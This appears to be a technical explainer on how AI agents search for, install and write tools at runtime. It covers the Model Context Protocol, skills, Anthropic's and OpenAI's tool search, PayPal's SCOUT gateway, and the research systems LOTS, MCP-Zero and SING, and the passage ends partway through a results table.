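# AI agents that discover, install or write their own tools at runtime

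## Tools, tool lists and when a list counts as fixed

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it finishes the task. A tool is a function or program that the model can call, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. In a simple agent, a developer writes the list of tools beforehand, and the agent can use only those. Many current agents also search large catalogues, connect to tool servers that they find in public directories, and write new programs during a task, so the developer's list, or *tool inventory*, no longer covers everything the agent can use. Whether any inventory can still be complete depends largely on what "a fixed list" means, and the possible meanings are easier to understand after seeing what happens when a model calls a tool.

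### How a model calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so the software around it, called the *harness*, carries out actions such as opening a file or sending a message. At the start of a task, the harness gives the model the user's request and a set of tool definitions, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and an argument format. To use a tool, the model outputs structured text, typically JSON, that names the tool and fills in the arguments. The harness runs the matching program and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

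Suppose a firm's accounts department has an assistant with two tools, `read_invoice` and `send_email`. An employee asks it to tell a colleague how much the March printing bill was. The model emits a call to `read_invoice` with an invoice number, and the harness returns the text of the invoice. The model then emits a call to `send_email` with an address and a message, the harness sends the message, and the model reports that it has finished.

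Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, give a formal version of this loop. The agent has a tool inventory *D*. Running a tool *d* with arguments *u*, while the environment is in state *s*, produces feedback *f* and a new state *s′*:

Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s′*)

At each step, the agent either picks a tool from the tool set *D* and gives it valid arguments, or finishes with an answer. The state changes and the history grows with each step, but *D* has no time index, so the agent chooses from the same tools throughout the task. The same survey also covers systems that retrieve or create tools during a task, and for those *D* would need a time index.

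The model has only a tool's definition to work from, and it can get the call wrong. Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* describes models that invent argument names, leave out required fields or mix up the formats of different operations. A harness can catch many of these errors by comparing the call with the declared format, but it can't catch a correctly formatted call that sends an email to the wrong person this way.

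### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An *MCP server* is a program that offers one or more tools through the protocol. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. A year later, Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reports more than 10,000 active public MCP servers.

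A `tools/list` request returns the definitions of the server's tools, and a `tools/call` request runs one of them. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) gives a sample call for the current version of the protocol, which runs a tool named `search` with one argument, the query "otters". The tool's name also appears in a header of the web request, so that a gateway between agent and server can allow or refuse the call without reading the rest of the request.

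The reply to `tools/list` can change while an agent is at work. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, a documentation page for Python developers, says "A server's catalog is not fixed." The client, the part of the harness that talks to the server, can ask to be notified of such changes. It sends a `subscriptions/listen` request that specifies the kinds of notice it wants, such as changes to the tool list, and the server keeps the reply open and sends notices through it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids the server from sending kinds that the client did not request, and Model Context Protocol's *Notification Subscriptions* explains that the server honours only the kinds it has declared it supports. After a notice, the client can fetch the list again and give the new definitions to the model.

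Earlier versions of MCP tied all this to a session between client and server. The July 2026 version has no protocol sessions, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the tool list no longer varies between connections. It can still change over time. Each reply now includes a hint, in milliseconds, about how long the client may treat it as fresh. A harness that never subscribes and relies on a saved copy may therefore show the model definitions that the server has since replaced. A harness that subscribes and immediately passes on every change may give the model a tool that nobody at the firm has looked at.

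### Skills

A *skill* is a folder that packages know-how for a class of tasks. It contains a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and written instructions, and it may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. According to the website of the Agent Skills format, an agent loads skills in three stages. At startup, it loads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions. It then follows them, running the bundled scripts or opening the reference files as needed. The accounts assistant might have a skill for closing the books at the end of the month, with instructions on which totals to check and a script that adds them up.

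*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such skills, compares a tool to a system call and a skill to a library routine. It defines a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface and no decision-making inside it. A skill has four parts, written *S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*): a condition *C* for when it applies, a policy *π* for what to do, a condition *T* for when to stop, and an interface *R* through which an agent or another skill can invoke it. The policy may be prose, code or a mixture. This definition is stricter than the SKILL.md file format, which doesn't require an explicit stopping condition. Jiang and colleagues assign a separate permission to each tool, but for skills they use a trust tier, a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) and a record of where the skill came from.

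Skills are awkward to inventory because they don't have to appear in the tool list. If the agent already has a tool that runs scripts, it runs a new skill's scripts through that tool, so no new name appears in a log of tool names.

Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December, but it no longer owns the format. On October 22, 2026, it announced in *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) that it was giving the foundation the name and logo, the GitHub organization and the web domain. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) confirmed the transfer the same day. David Soria Parra and Mahesh Murag now lead a group of maintainers who work at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and elsewhere but take part in a personal capacity. A steering committee from several companies guides the standard. More than 70 agent platforms support the format.

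The foundation took over a file format, a much smaller job than taking responsibility for the skills people write in it. In *Agent Skills*, the foundation's own account of the project, Jones reports that one popular registry has a million skills, with nearly 280 million installations. Anthropic's proposed roadmap includes security guidance for people who write and install skills, but neither Anthropic nor the foundation announced a plan to approve individual skills.

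### Four sets of tools

An agent can "have" a tool in at least four senses. *Declared* tools are those the developer has made available to a request. *Loaded* tools are those whose definitions are in the model's context, the text available to it at that moment. *Reachable* tools are listed in registries, searchable directories from which the agent could connect to a server or install a skill. *Writable* tools do not exist yet, but the agent could write and run them.

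The *Codex Tool Reference* (2026) lists 232 tool interfaces and 44 skills that were available in one working session of Codex, OpenAI's agent, on August 31, 2026. The tools include 89 for the code-hosting service GitHub, 21 for Gmail and 9 for the property site Zillow. The main files of the 44 skills total about 615,000 characters. An agent that follows the three-stage loading scheme keeps almost all of this text out of the model's context until a task needs it, so the loaded set can be far smaller than the declared one. Tool search has the same effect for tools. It is itself a tool, which the model uses to search a declared catalogue and load the definitions it needs.

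The tools an agent can reach outnumber those on its list by several orders of magnitude, and the developer does not control which ones exist from one day to the next. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* provides a single command for installing each skill, which an agent with a terminal can run itself.

Nobody can list every tool an agent could write. The Codex session included two tools for a JavaScript interpreter, which lets an agent run any program it can write, within the limits of its environment. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, recalls that interest in MCP waned when it became clear that an agent with a terminal and `curl`, a program for making web requests, could do most of what MCP did, and more flexibly. By that account, a terminal is a single entry in the inventory that can replace much of the rest.

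Tools also move between the sets. A reachable skill becomes available once the agent installs it, and a writable tool becomes an actual one once the agent saves the script. The Codex inventory listed four tools under plugin management, and its contents could change with the installed plugins, so some tools on the list apparently affect what the list contains.

### Three senses of "fixed"

A tool list can be fixed in its names, its code or its effects. If its *names* are fixed, its entries don't change over time, and on a strict reading neither do their descriptions and argument formats. If its *code* is fixed, each entry runs the same program whenever the agent calls it. If its *effects* are fixed, the range of things the agent could do stays the same, including which files it could change, which people it could write to and which accounts it could charge. In the notation of Xu and colleagues,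 these mean holding constant the inventory *D*, the function Exec and the set of states the agent could reach, respectively.

The accounts assistant shows how a tool list can be fixed in one sense but not in another. On the day of the review, the assistant has its two tools, an outside vendor supplies the code for `send_email`, and the firm's mail account can send only to addresses inside the firm. The three later changes described next each start from that day's arrangement.

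| Change | Names | Code | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor renames `send_email` to `mail_send` | Changed | Same | Same |
| The vendor makes `send_email` copy every message to an archive address inside the firm | Same | Changed | Same |
| The firm's administrator lets the mail account write to outside addresses | Same | Same | Wider |

An alarm that compares names would go off for the harmless renaming and miss the other two changes. The archive copy does not widen the agent's reach, because the agent could already write to that address. But every message now has an extra recipient whom the reviewers did not know about, so fixed effects in this sense do not guarantee unchanged behaviour. When the administrator opens the mail account to the outside, the tools stay the same but a *permission* changes. A permission is the authority to have an effect, as distinct from the tool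 that attempts it.

Code is hard to hold constant when it runs on someone else's machine. If the vendor offers `send_email` through a remote MCP server, the firm receives the tool's definition but not its code. Notices of changes to the tool list do not solve this, because the vendor can rewrite the code without changing the tool's name, description or argument format, which leaves the list unchanged.

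If the assistant also has a third tool, `run_python`, which runs any Python program the model writes, the three names on the list and the interpreter's code can stay the same for years while the agent writes new tools every day. A sandbox that cuts the interpreter off from the network and most files may still set a firm limit on the agent's possible effects, but a reader cannot tell from the tool list where that limit is. The list is fixed in two senses, arguably in all three, but a reader can learn very little from it about what the agent will do.

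A tool's effects are harder to write down than its name or version. Names take a few lines, and a firm that holds a copy of a program can identify its version exactly. But the effects of an email depend partly on its reader, and even a message sent inside the firm can persuade a colleague to pay a false invoice. Any statement of possible effects therefore has to leave some out, and it usually covers only what the software can directly read, change or contact.

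### Why anyone wanted a fixed list

If a tool list exists before the agent runs, someone can review it by reading each definition, asking what the tool is for and removing the tools that the task does not need. Willison had come to see a terminal as the more flexible choice, but returned to MCP partly because its tools are "easier to audit and control" than a shell with internet access. Smaller models can also use them reasonably well.

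Testing is also easier with two tools whose argument formats are known, because a tester can try ordinary inputs, malformed inputs and the likely combinations. According to Jiang and colleagues, verifying a tool means checking its input and output format, whereas verifying a skill means checking that the outcome is correct and safe. Verifying a skill is more work, and the results of either kind of test are valid only until the code changes.

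If tool names are stable, an investigator who reads a month-old log entry for `send_email` can tell which tool the agent called, and a gateway can enforce rules that refer to tools by name. But the investigator can't tell which version of the program ran unless someone recorded it separately.

The most ambitious reason for fixing a tool list is to keep an agent to its intended purpose. An assistant that can only read invoices and send internal email seems limited to accounts work, whatever a user or a malicious document tells it to do. The developer is relying on the list to limit the assistant's effects, but the list is only a set of tool names. It comes close to limiting effects when it contains two narrow tools and the mail account is restricted, but falls far short when it includes `run_python`.

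Developers and researchers disagree about what to do with that gap. Some have the developer declare a catalogue in advance and let the model search it for tools. Others want agents to find and install tools from registries, arguing that no developer can foresee every task. Some make the more radical proposal that agents write their own tools and keep the ones that work. Advocates of a reviewed tool set would let an agent use only tools that someone has already approved. Advocates of permission limits would leave the choice of tools largely open and restrict what the agent can read, change or contact.

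## Searching a catalogue declared in advance

A developer who wants an agent to have hundreds of tools can keep the declared list fixed and change only which definitions the model sees. Tool search, in which the model looks up definitions as it needs them, can be seen as an example of this. The developer still writes the list before the agent runs, and a reviewer can still read it. The search only determines which definitions take up space in the model's context. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer tool search to developers, and it is on by default in Anthropic's kit for building agents.

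### Why hide definitions from the model

Tool definitions take up space in a model's context. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool* gives the example of an agent connected to five common MCP servers: GitHub, the messaging service Slack, and the monitoring services Sentry, Grafana and Splunk. Their definitions take up about 55,000 tokens (the fragments of words in which a model reads text) before the model does any work. Large companies have bigger catalogues. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) reports that tool definitions at the payments company PayPal used to fill 140,200 tokens of a 200,000-token context, or 70.1%, before the user typed anything.

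With caching, a provider can store the processed beginning of a prompt and reuse it, so the developer does not pay full price for the same tool definitions each time. But as Saha and colleagues point out, the definitions still occupy the context, and the model still has to choose among all of them.

Tool search is also meant to help the model choose the right tool. Anthropic states that Claude gets worse at this once it has more than 30 to 50 tools available. The documentation doesn't include the measurements behind this range, but there was a similar decline in an experiment on a much smaller model. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) enlarged a tool registry from 30 to 240 tools while keeping the tasks the same. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, fell to 34.5% when it was given every tool, but stayed at 53.8%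 or above when it was given only a subset chosen for the task.

### Anthropic's search, step by step

Suppose the accounts assistant has grown from two tools to 200, and an employee asks which supplier invoices are overdue. Anthropic's tool search handles the request as follows.

1. The firm's software sends all 200 definitions, plus the search tool, and marks 198 of the definitions `defer_loading: true`. At least one tool, normally the search tool, must stay unmarked. Anthropic advises leaving the three to five most used tools unmarked as well.
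2. Anthropic's API, the interface through which the software reaches the model, puts only the unmarked tools into the context. Claude sees the search tool, `read_invoice` and `send_email`.
3. Claude calls the search tool with a query about overdue invoices.
4. The API compares the query with the names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions of the tools in the request. It returns references to the matching tools, each of which is little more than a name such as `list_overdue_invoices`.
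5. The API expands each reference into the full definition and passes it to Claude.
6. Claude calls `list_overdue_invoices`, and the firm's harness runs it like any other tool.

The developer chooses between two kinds of search. In the first, Claude writes a regular expression, or regex, which is a pattern that text either matches or does not. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, from June 2026, gives `get_.*_data` as an example. Here `.*` stands for any run of text, so the pattern finds both `get_user_data` and `get_weather_data`. A vertical bar means "or", so `database.*query|query.*database` finds the two words in either order. A regex matches only the text it specifies, so `overdue` misses a tool whose description mentions only "late payments".

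The second kind is BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. Claude writes the query in ordinary language. A shared word counts for more if it is rare in the catalogue, each repetition adds less than the one before, and matches in long descriptions count for less because those descriptions contain more words to match. If 150 of the firm's tools mention "invoice" and two mention "overdue", a match on "overdue" will add much more to a tool's score than a match on "invoice". BM25 handles loosely worded queries better than a regex does, but it also depends on shared words. Developers who want to search by meaning can write their own search and return the references themselves.

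According to the June version, each search returned three to five references. The default is now up to five, and Claude can set the limit anywhere from 1 to 10,000. Since a request can contain at most 10,000 deferred tools, Claude could in principle load a whole catalogue with one very broad search.

Tool definitions that Claude has found stay available in later turns. In Anthropic's agent kit, they last until the software condenses older messages to save space, after which the agent has to search again. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list instead of an error, so Claude cannot tell from the result whether the catalogue lacks the tool or the query used the wrong words.

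### What the saving amounts to

Anthropic says the number of definition tokens typically falls by more than 85%. In the five-server example, that would reduce 55,000 tokens to fewer than 8,250.

The stated reduction is realistic for a task that needs a handful of tools, but an agent that keeps searching through a long and varied task will save less. According to Anthropic, fifty tools take 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, or 200 to 400 each. At 400 tokens each, five tools that are always loaded take 2,000 tokens, and each search that returns five more adds another 2,000. After one search, the context holds about 4,000 tokens of definitions, a saving of about 93%. After three, it holds 8,000, just under the 8,250 mark, and a fourth search would exceed it. This estimate leaves out the search tool's own definition and the text of the queries, which are short.

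OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, describes a test on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a public benchmark by the company Scale, with all 36 of the benchmark's MCP servers switched on. In one run the model saw every function from the start, and in the other all the servers were behind tool search. Tool search cut total token use by 47% with the same accuracy.

Anthropic's 85% is the reduction in definition tokens only, while OpenAI's 47% is the reduction in all the tokens the model read and wrote, including the task, the results of its calls and its reasoning. If OpenAI's search also removed 85% of the definition tokens, definitions would have made up about 55% of the original total. The whole-task figure is more useful for estimating a bill, although the saving in money may be smaller because cached tokens cost less.

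The equal accuracy slightly weakens the argument that long lists confuse models. If the definitions from 36 servers had badly impaired GPT-5.4's choices, hiding most of them should have raised its score. The model may have coped well with the long list, or better choices may have made up for tools that the search failed to find. OpenAI's result fits either explanation. For strong models, tool search seems more useful for saving tokens than for improving accuracy.

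Each search also takes time because it adds a round trip between the model and the software. Anthropic notes that with fewer than about ten tools, loading them all at the start is usually faster.

### What the request fixes

A reference can only point to a tool that the developer included in the request. If it names any other tool, Anthropic's API rejects the request with the error "Tool reference 'unknown_tool' not found in available tools". Developers can also write their own search, using any method and any database, but each tool it returns must already be fully defined in the request. The tools' names, descriptions and argument formats are therefore fixed for the length of the request, and in this sense search leaves the inventory unchanged.

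Declaring a whole MCP server is less secure than declaring individual tools. With the feature described in Anthropic's *MCP connector*, the developer's request contains the server's address, and the API fetches the list of tools from the server. Because that list can change while the agent is working, Anthropic introduced a beta feature in September 2026 that records the list and reuses it for the rest of the conversation. A developer can also copy the recorded list into later requests, so that the API no longer fetches it from the server. This *pinning* keeps the tool definitions constant, but the code that runs the tools can still change.

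Developers can also enable only the tools they name, which keeps newly added tools away from Claude. Without pinning, however, the server's owner could still rewrite the description of an approved tool. Another beta feature lets the developer's software add a server partway through a conversation, so a list that is fixed for one request may be longer in the next.

Search makes a catalogue easy to enlarge, and a larger catalogue is harder to review even if it is fixed. The accounts assistant may load only five of its 198 deferred tools on a given day, but it could find any of the others with one query, and a malicious document could prompt it to do so. The reviewer therefore has to read the whole declared list, even if the assistant loads only a few of the tools. At a minute per definition, a catalogue of 10,000 tools would take about 167 hours. Testing also gets harder, because rewording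 a request can lead the model to load different tools.

### Hosted and client-executed search

OpenAI offers two forms of tool search, and only one requires a catalogue in advance. In *hosted* search, as OpenAI's *Tool search* explains, the developer declares the tools in the request and OpenAI's servers search them, much as Anthropic's do. The main difference from Anthropic's search is what the model sees at the start. OpenAI lets developers group functions into a *namespace*, such as `crm` for customer records and orders. The model first sees the namespace's name and description, and loads the functions inside when it needs them. If a developer defers a function outside any namespace, the model still sees its name and description, so the search mostly saves the space its argument format would take. OpenAI therefore recommends using namespaces, ideally with fewer than ten functions in each.

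In *client-executed* search, the developer's application runs the search. OpenAI's worked example starts with a request that contains only the search tool. The user wants to know when order 42 will arrive. The model emits a search call with the goal of finding a shipping tool for that order, then stops. The application looks for a suitable tool by whatever method its developer chose and sends back the complete definition of `get_shipping_eta`, which takes an order number. On the next turn, the model calls `get_shipping_eta` like any other function, although the original request did not mention it.

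OpenAI's client-executed search lets an application supply tools that were not declared in advance. Anthropic's custom search returns a tool's name, which the API checks against the definitions in the request. OpenAI's returns the definition itself, so the API has no earlier list to check it against. The application might take that definition from a table of twelve tools the firm approved last year or from a public registry that anyone can add to, and the model receives the same kind of message in both cases.

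OpenAI recommends this form when the right tools depend on the project, the customer or some other state that is impractical to declare at the start. It calls returning tools from outside the original request an advanced workflow, and tells developers to validate the argument formats carefully and "only expose trusted tool definitions". OpenAI leaves developers to decide what makes a definition trusted.

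The developer still controls which tools the model can use. The model can ask for a tool, but the application decides what to return and must be able to run the function when the model calls it. If a firm searches only its own approved table, its inventory is as fixed as that table. But a reviewer who reads the request will see only the search tool, and would have to examine the lookup code and the data behind it to learn what other tools are available. If that code queries a public registry, the firm has moved from searching a catalogue to discovering tools, as in research systems such as MCP-Zero, where the agent describes the tool it lacks.

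OpenAI's interface also lets the application add tools without a search, by inserting an `additional_tools` item at any point in the conversation. The model can use those tools from then on. Tools that the model has loaded through search also remain callable in later turns. To withdraw one, the application has to edit the earlier search result, which invalidates the provider's cached copy of the conversation from that result onward, so it is easier to let the loaded set grow.

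### A gateway for a whole company

PayPal's tool search system, SCOUT, serves many agents at once. Saha and colleagues described it in August 2026. It sits in a gateway between the company's AI applications and its internal MCP servers, which together offer more than 2,000 tools. When an application requests the tool list, the gateway returns two entries, `tool_search` and `execute_tool`. The model searches with the first, reads the definitions that come back (five by default) and passes the chosen tool's name and arguments to the second. Since both are ordinary MCP tools, SCOUT works with unmodified clients, including Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot.

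Saha and colleagues report that tool definitions now take 1,300 tokens instead of 140,200, a 99% reduction. In a spot check, the definitions returned by a search averaged about 2,500 tokens, so a session with several searches still uses far fewer than 140,200.

SCOUT searches by words, using BM25, and by meaning at the same time. For the search by meaning, a model turns the query and each tool's description into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. SCOUT then looks for the tools whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. This can find tools that BM25 misses. One test query was for a tool to send a Slack message to a channel, but PayPal uses Microsoft Teams, and no tool description in the catalogue contains the word "Slack". BM25 found nothing, while the embedding search found `teams_send_message`.

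SCOUT then merges the two rankings by giving each tool a score of 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appears in and adding the scores. A tool that comes tenth by meaning and second by words scores 1/70 + 1/62, or about 0.030. A tool that comes first by meaning but is missing from the word list scores 1/61, or about 0.016, so it ranks lower. The method favours tools that appear in both lists. When SCOUT needs five results, it takes 15 candidates from each list so that more tools can appear in both.

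The team tested retrieval with 49 queries on the live catalogue. They set aside four for which PayPal had no suitable tool, such as a request to take a screenshot of a web page. For the other 45, a correct tool was among the first five results 95.6% of the time. They also report that the first result was correct 84.8% of the time, but this figure is doubtful because it is higher than the rates for both sets of queries it combines, which were 84.6% for the original queries and 75.6% for a harder set added later. Weighting those two rates by the number of queries gives about 78%.

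The top-five figure matters more in practice, because the model reads all five definitions before it chooses. When a query asked to schedule a meeting, SCOUT ranked `respond_to_meeting` first and the correct tool, `create_event`, second, but a capable model could still choose the right one. The test was small, at 45 queries, and it measured whether the search found the tool, not whether the agent completed the task. The four excluded queries also matter to users, and if they count as failures, SCOUT found a suitable tool for 43 of 49 requests, or 88%. Better search could not have helped with those four, because the catalogue didn't contain the tools they needed.

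Saha and colleagues acknowledge that poor tool descriptions weaken any search of this kind. MCP server developers write their own descriptions, and some write them badly. Neither kind of search reliably finds a poorly described tool, and SCOUT cannot detect that it has missed one. A company could build, review and approve a tool that its agents almost never use. The usual remedy is to write descriptions with search in mind. Anthropic recommends names like `search_slack_messages` over `query_slack`, and descriptions full of the words users are likely to type. This gives whoever writes the description some influence over how often agents pick the tool. Retrieving skills from large collections has similar problems.

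SCOUT's catalogue is less fixed than the tool list in an Anthropic request. An administrator approves each server before its tools become searchable, but those tools can change afterwards. Every 15 minutes, a scheduled job checks for servers whose definitions have changed, fetches the new definitions and indexes them without human involvement.

The two names that the model sees never change, and they are as uninformative as `run_python` was in the accounts assistant's list. A log of tool names alone would show `execute_tool` over and over. PayPal avoids this by also recording the intended tool and server for each failed call and ranking the tools that agents use most.

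### Choosing a task's tools from experience

SCOUT does not learn from its searches, so it searches the whole catalogue even when agents have repeatedly succeeded at the same task with the same few tools. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed Likelihood-Only Tool Scoring (LOTS), a method that keeps a small set of tools for each recurring type of task and revises the set according to how much each tool's output contributed to earlier answers.

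To score a tool, LOTS takes a finished request and keeps the model's answer exactly as it was. It removes the tool's output from the record and calculates how probable the model would now find the same answer. The score of tool *s* on request *x* is the difference:

*I*ₓ(*s*) = *L*(*y* | *h*) − *L*(*y* | *h* without *s*)

Here *y* is the answer, *h* is the record of the request and its tool calls, and *L* is the average log-probability per token of the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the accounts assistant reports the March printing bill after calling `read_invoice` and a calendar tool. Removing the invoice text from the record lowers *L* from −0.30 to −1.40, so `read_invoice` scores 1.10. Removing only the calendar entry lowers *L* to −0.31, so the calendar tool scores 0.01. LOTS averages these scores over many requests of the same type and shows the model only the highest-ranked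 tools on later requests of that type.

Zhang and colleagues tested LOTS on three benchmarks, using open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. In the most controlled benchmark, each request came with 15 tools, eight of which were distractors. LOTS kept between 2.8 and 6.8 tools on average, and all eight models scored 3.8 to 25 percentage points higher than with the full list. All five models tested on multi-turn tool use improved, as did six of the seven tested with working tools. The seventh, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 8.04% to 7.14%.

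Choosing tools by their descriptions can lower accuracy. In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-7B answered 69.6% of requests correctly on the 15-tool benchmark with every tool visible, but only 19.3% with a subset chosen by BM25. Many of these tasks need a chain of tools, and BM25 probably missed tools in the middle of the chain because their descriptions have little in common with the user's request. This is not a direct test of the search that Anthropic, OpenAI or PayPal use, because BM25 chose the subset once for each type of task, and the model could not search again when it got stuck. On the multi-turn benchmark, BM25 subsets beat the full list for three of the five models and matched it for a fourth.

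Unlike searching afresh each time, LOTS keeps the chosen set between requests, so a reviewer can read the three to seven tools that the agent will see for a task before it starts. But the scores are a poor guide to which tools to approve. They measure how much the model relied on a tool's output, whether or not the answer was right. Zhang and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers often produce similar rankings, and they caution that a high score does not certify that a tool is safe. A tool that gives the model convincing false information could rank near the top.

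## The case for agents that find and install tools

No tool in PayPal's catalogue could handle four of the 49 queries in the company's test of its tool search. People who want agents to find tools at runtime expect every developer's catalogue to have such gaps, because nobody can foresee all the tasks an agent will be given. They would let the agent also search collections of tools that its developer did not write, and some would let it install what it finds.

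### Asking for a missing capability

*MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025) made this case early, arguing that an agent often learns what it needs only while it is working. Given the request "Debug the file", for example, the agent has to read the file, analyse and edit the code, then run it to check the fix, so it needs tools for the file system, for editing and for running commands. A search made before the work begins can compare only those three words with tool descriptions, and if it misses a tool, an agent that can't search again is stuck.

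Fei and colleagues add that users describe goals in everyday language, while tool descriptions name operations and the things they act on. A model that has worked out its next step can write a request worded much like a tool description, which makes the right tool easier to find.

Some proponents also object in principle to giving an agent a finished list of tools, which they think reduces it to a passive selector. The practical arguments don't depend on this objection. A developer can accept that models write better search queries than users do without wanting an agent to decide which capabilities to acquire. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tool search already lets the model write its own queries and search again during a task, so the practical arguments have largely prevailed. The remaining dispute is over which collection of tools the agent may search.

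MCP-Zero prompts the model to output a structured request whenever it can't do the current task with its own knowledge. The request has a `server` field, which names the platform or area of permission, and a `tool` field, which names the type of operation and its target. If an employee asks the accounts assistant whether a customer's payment has arrived, and the assistant has no banking tool, it might write "business bank account" in the `server` field and "list incoming payments" in the `tool` field.

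The software then matches servers before it matches tools. It turns the `server` field into an embedding and compares it with the description of every server. Those descriptions are often a single sentence, so Fei and colleagues had a language model write a longer summary of each server, and the software uses whichever text is the closer match. It keeps the best servers, compares the `tool` field with the description of each of their tools, and ranks the tools by this score:

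score = (*s*_server × *s*_tool) × max(*s*_server, *s*_tool)

Each *s* is a cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. The following example uses invented similarities to compare two candidates for the payment request.

| Candidate | Server similarity | Tool similarity | Product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_transactions` on a banking server | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.384 |
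| `list_receipts` on a bookkeeping server | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.343 |

The product alone would put the bookkeeping tool narrowly ahead. Multiplying by the larger similarity reverses the order, because it gives extra weight to a very close match at either level. The two levels count equally, so a tool with a similarity of 0.80 on a server with 0.60 would also score 0.384. A closely matching tool on a vaguely described server can still rank first, if the server passed the first stage.

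MCP-Zero gives the model the full definition of the top tool or top few tools. If none fits, the model rewrites its request and the software searches again. The model can request tools for each new step, collecting them from several servers in one task. If it concludes that no suitable tool exists, it relies on what it learned in training. That would be a bad idea for the payment question, because nothing in the model's training can show whether the money arrived.

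### What the tests measured

Fei and colleagues built their test collection from the official MCP repository in April 2025. They found 396 servers and kept the 308 with proper tool definitions and enough documentation. Those servers offer 2,797 tools, whose definitions would take up 248,100 tokens.

In one experiment, three models had to find a target tool in collections of 1 to 2,797 tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with MCP-Zero than with every tool definition in the context. GPT-4.1 already did well with the full list, and MCP-Zero made no difference to its accuracy. The queries were task descriptions drawn from the collection itself, which probably made the targets easier to find. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Keyword search put a correct skill in the top five 94.6% of the time when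 the person who built the search system also wrote the test queries, but only 50.4% of the time when the queries did not echo the descriptions.

The second experiment used 48 tools and conversations from APIBank, an existing benchmark. With all 48 definitions in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right tool in 69.2% of single-turn conversations. With MCP-Zero, it did so in 95.2%, and the average token count fell from 6,308 to 111. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose only slightly, from 94.7% to 95.2%. Like OpenAI's later test of tool search, this suggests that the main benefit for a strong model is using fewer tokens.

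In the same experiment, searches worked better with requests the models wrote than with the user's own words. Searches using the user's words found the right tool 71.6% of the time in single-turn conversations and 65.1% in longer ones, while those using the models' requests found it between 90% and 97% of the time. Two of the three models, though, did better when they started with only the few tools relevant to the subject than when they asked for tools through MCP-Zero. With the short list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly in every multi-turn case, against 91.4% with MCP-Zero. GPT-4.1 also did better with the short list, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with MCP-Zero, at 93.0% against 91.4%.

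APIBank doesn't group its tools into servers, so Fei and colleagues skipped the server stage there, and the experiment didn't test the two-level score. It also checked only whether the first result was the right tool, and no agent had to use that tool to finish a job.

### Searching by intention

A year later, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SING*, compared MCP-Zero with their own system on tasks that agents had to carry out. They accept the case for searching during a task but see two weak points in MCP-Zero. Many MCP servers have vague or incomplete tool descriptions, and a single request may leave out steps that the task requires. For example, an agent asked for the distance between two national parks may have to convert both names to coordinates before it can calculate the distance, and a search for "distance" can miss the conversion tool.

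Before any user arrives, SING builds a graph of 31,756 nodes that links servers, tools and short *intentions*, each a verb and an object. A language model writes realistic requests that each tool could serve, extends some of them into tasks that need several tools in a row, and extracts the intentions from these. Tools on different servers can share an intention, and SING also links tools that follow one another in a sample task.

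During a task, the agent breaks the request into subtasks, and SING matches each subtask to intentions in the graph. It then runs Personalized PageRank, which scores each node by how often a random walk would visit it if the walk started at the matched nodes and regularly returned to them. A match on measuring distance can therefore lead to the conversion tool that usually comes before it. After choosing servers, SING ranks each tool by the sum of its graph score, the subtask's similarity to the tool's description, and the subtask's similarity to the tool's closest intention.

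At every step the agent can search, call a tool or answer. Shi and colleagues write the effect of a search as

*T*ⱼ = *T*ⱼ₋₁ ∪ Δ*T*ⱼ

where *T*ⱼ is the set of tools the agent can use after step *j* and Δ*T*ⱼ is what the search has just found. The set starts empty. This is the time index that the fixed inventory *D* lacked, and the developer can't write out the later sets beforehand because they depend on what the agent meets on the way.

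The team collected 1,141 servers from three public directories and kept 779, which provide 7,471 tools. The table shows the agent's results on three benchmarks when it searched this whole collection and when it received the servers that each benchmark's designers intended it to use.

| Benchmark and measure | MCP-Zero | SING | Right servers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe, success rate | 35.0% | 45.1% | 40.3% |
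| MCP-Atlas, pass rate | 34.0% | 40.2% | 65.2% |
| MCP-Bench, overall score | 66.7% | 67.5% | 73.8% |

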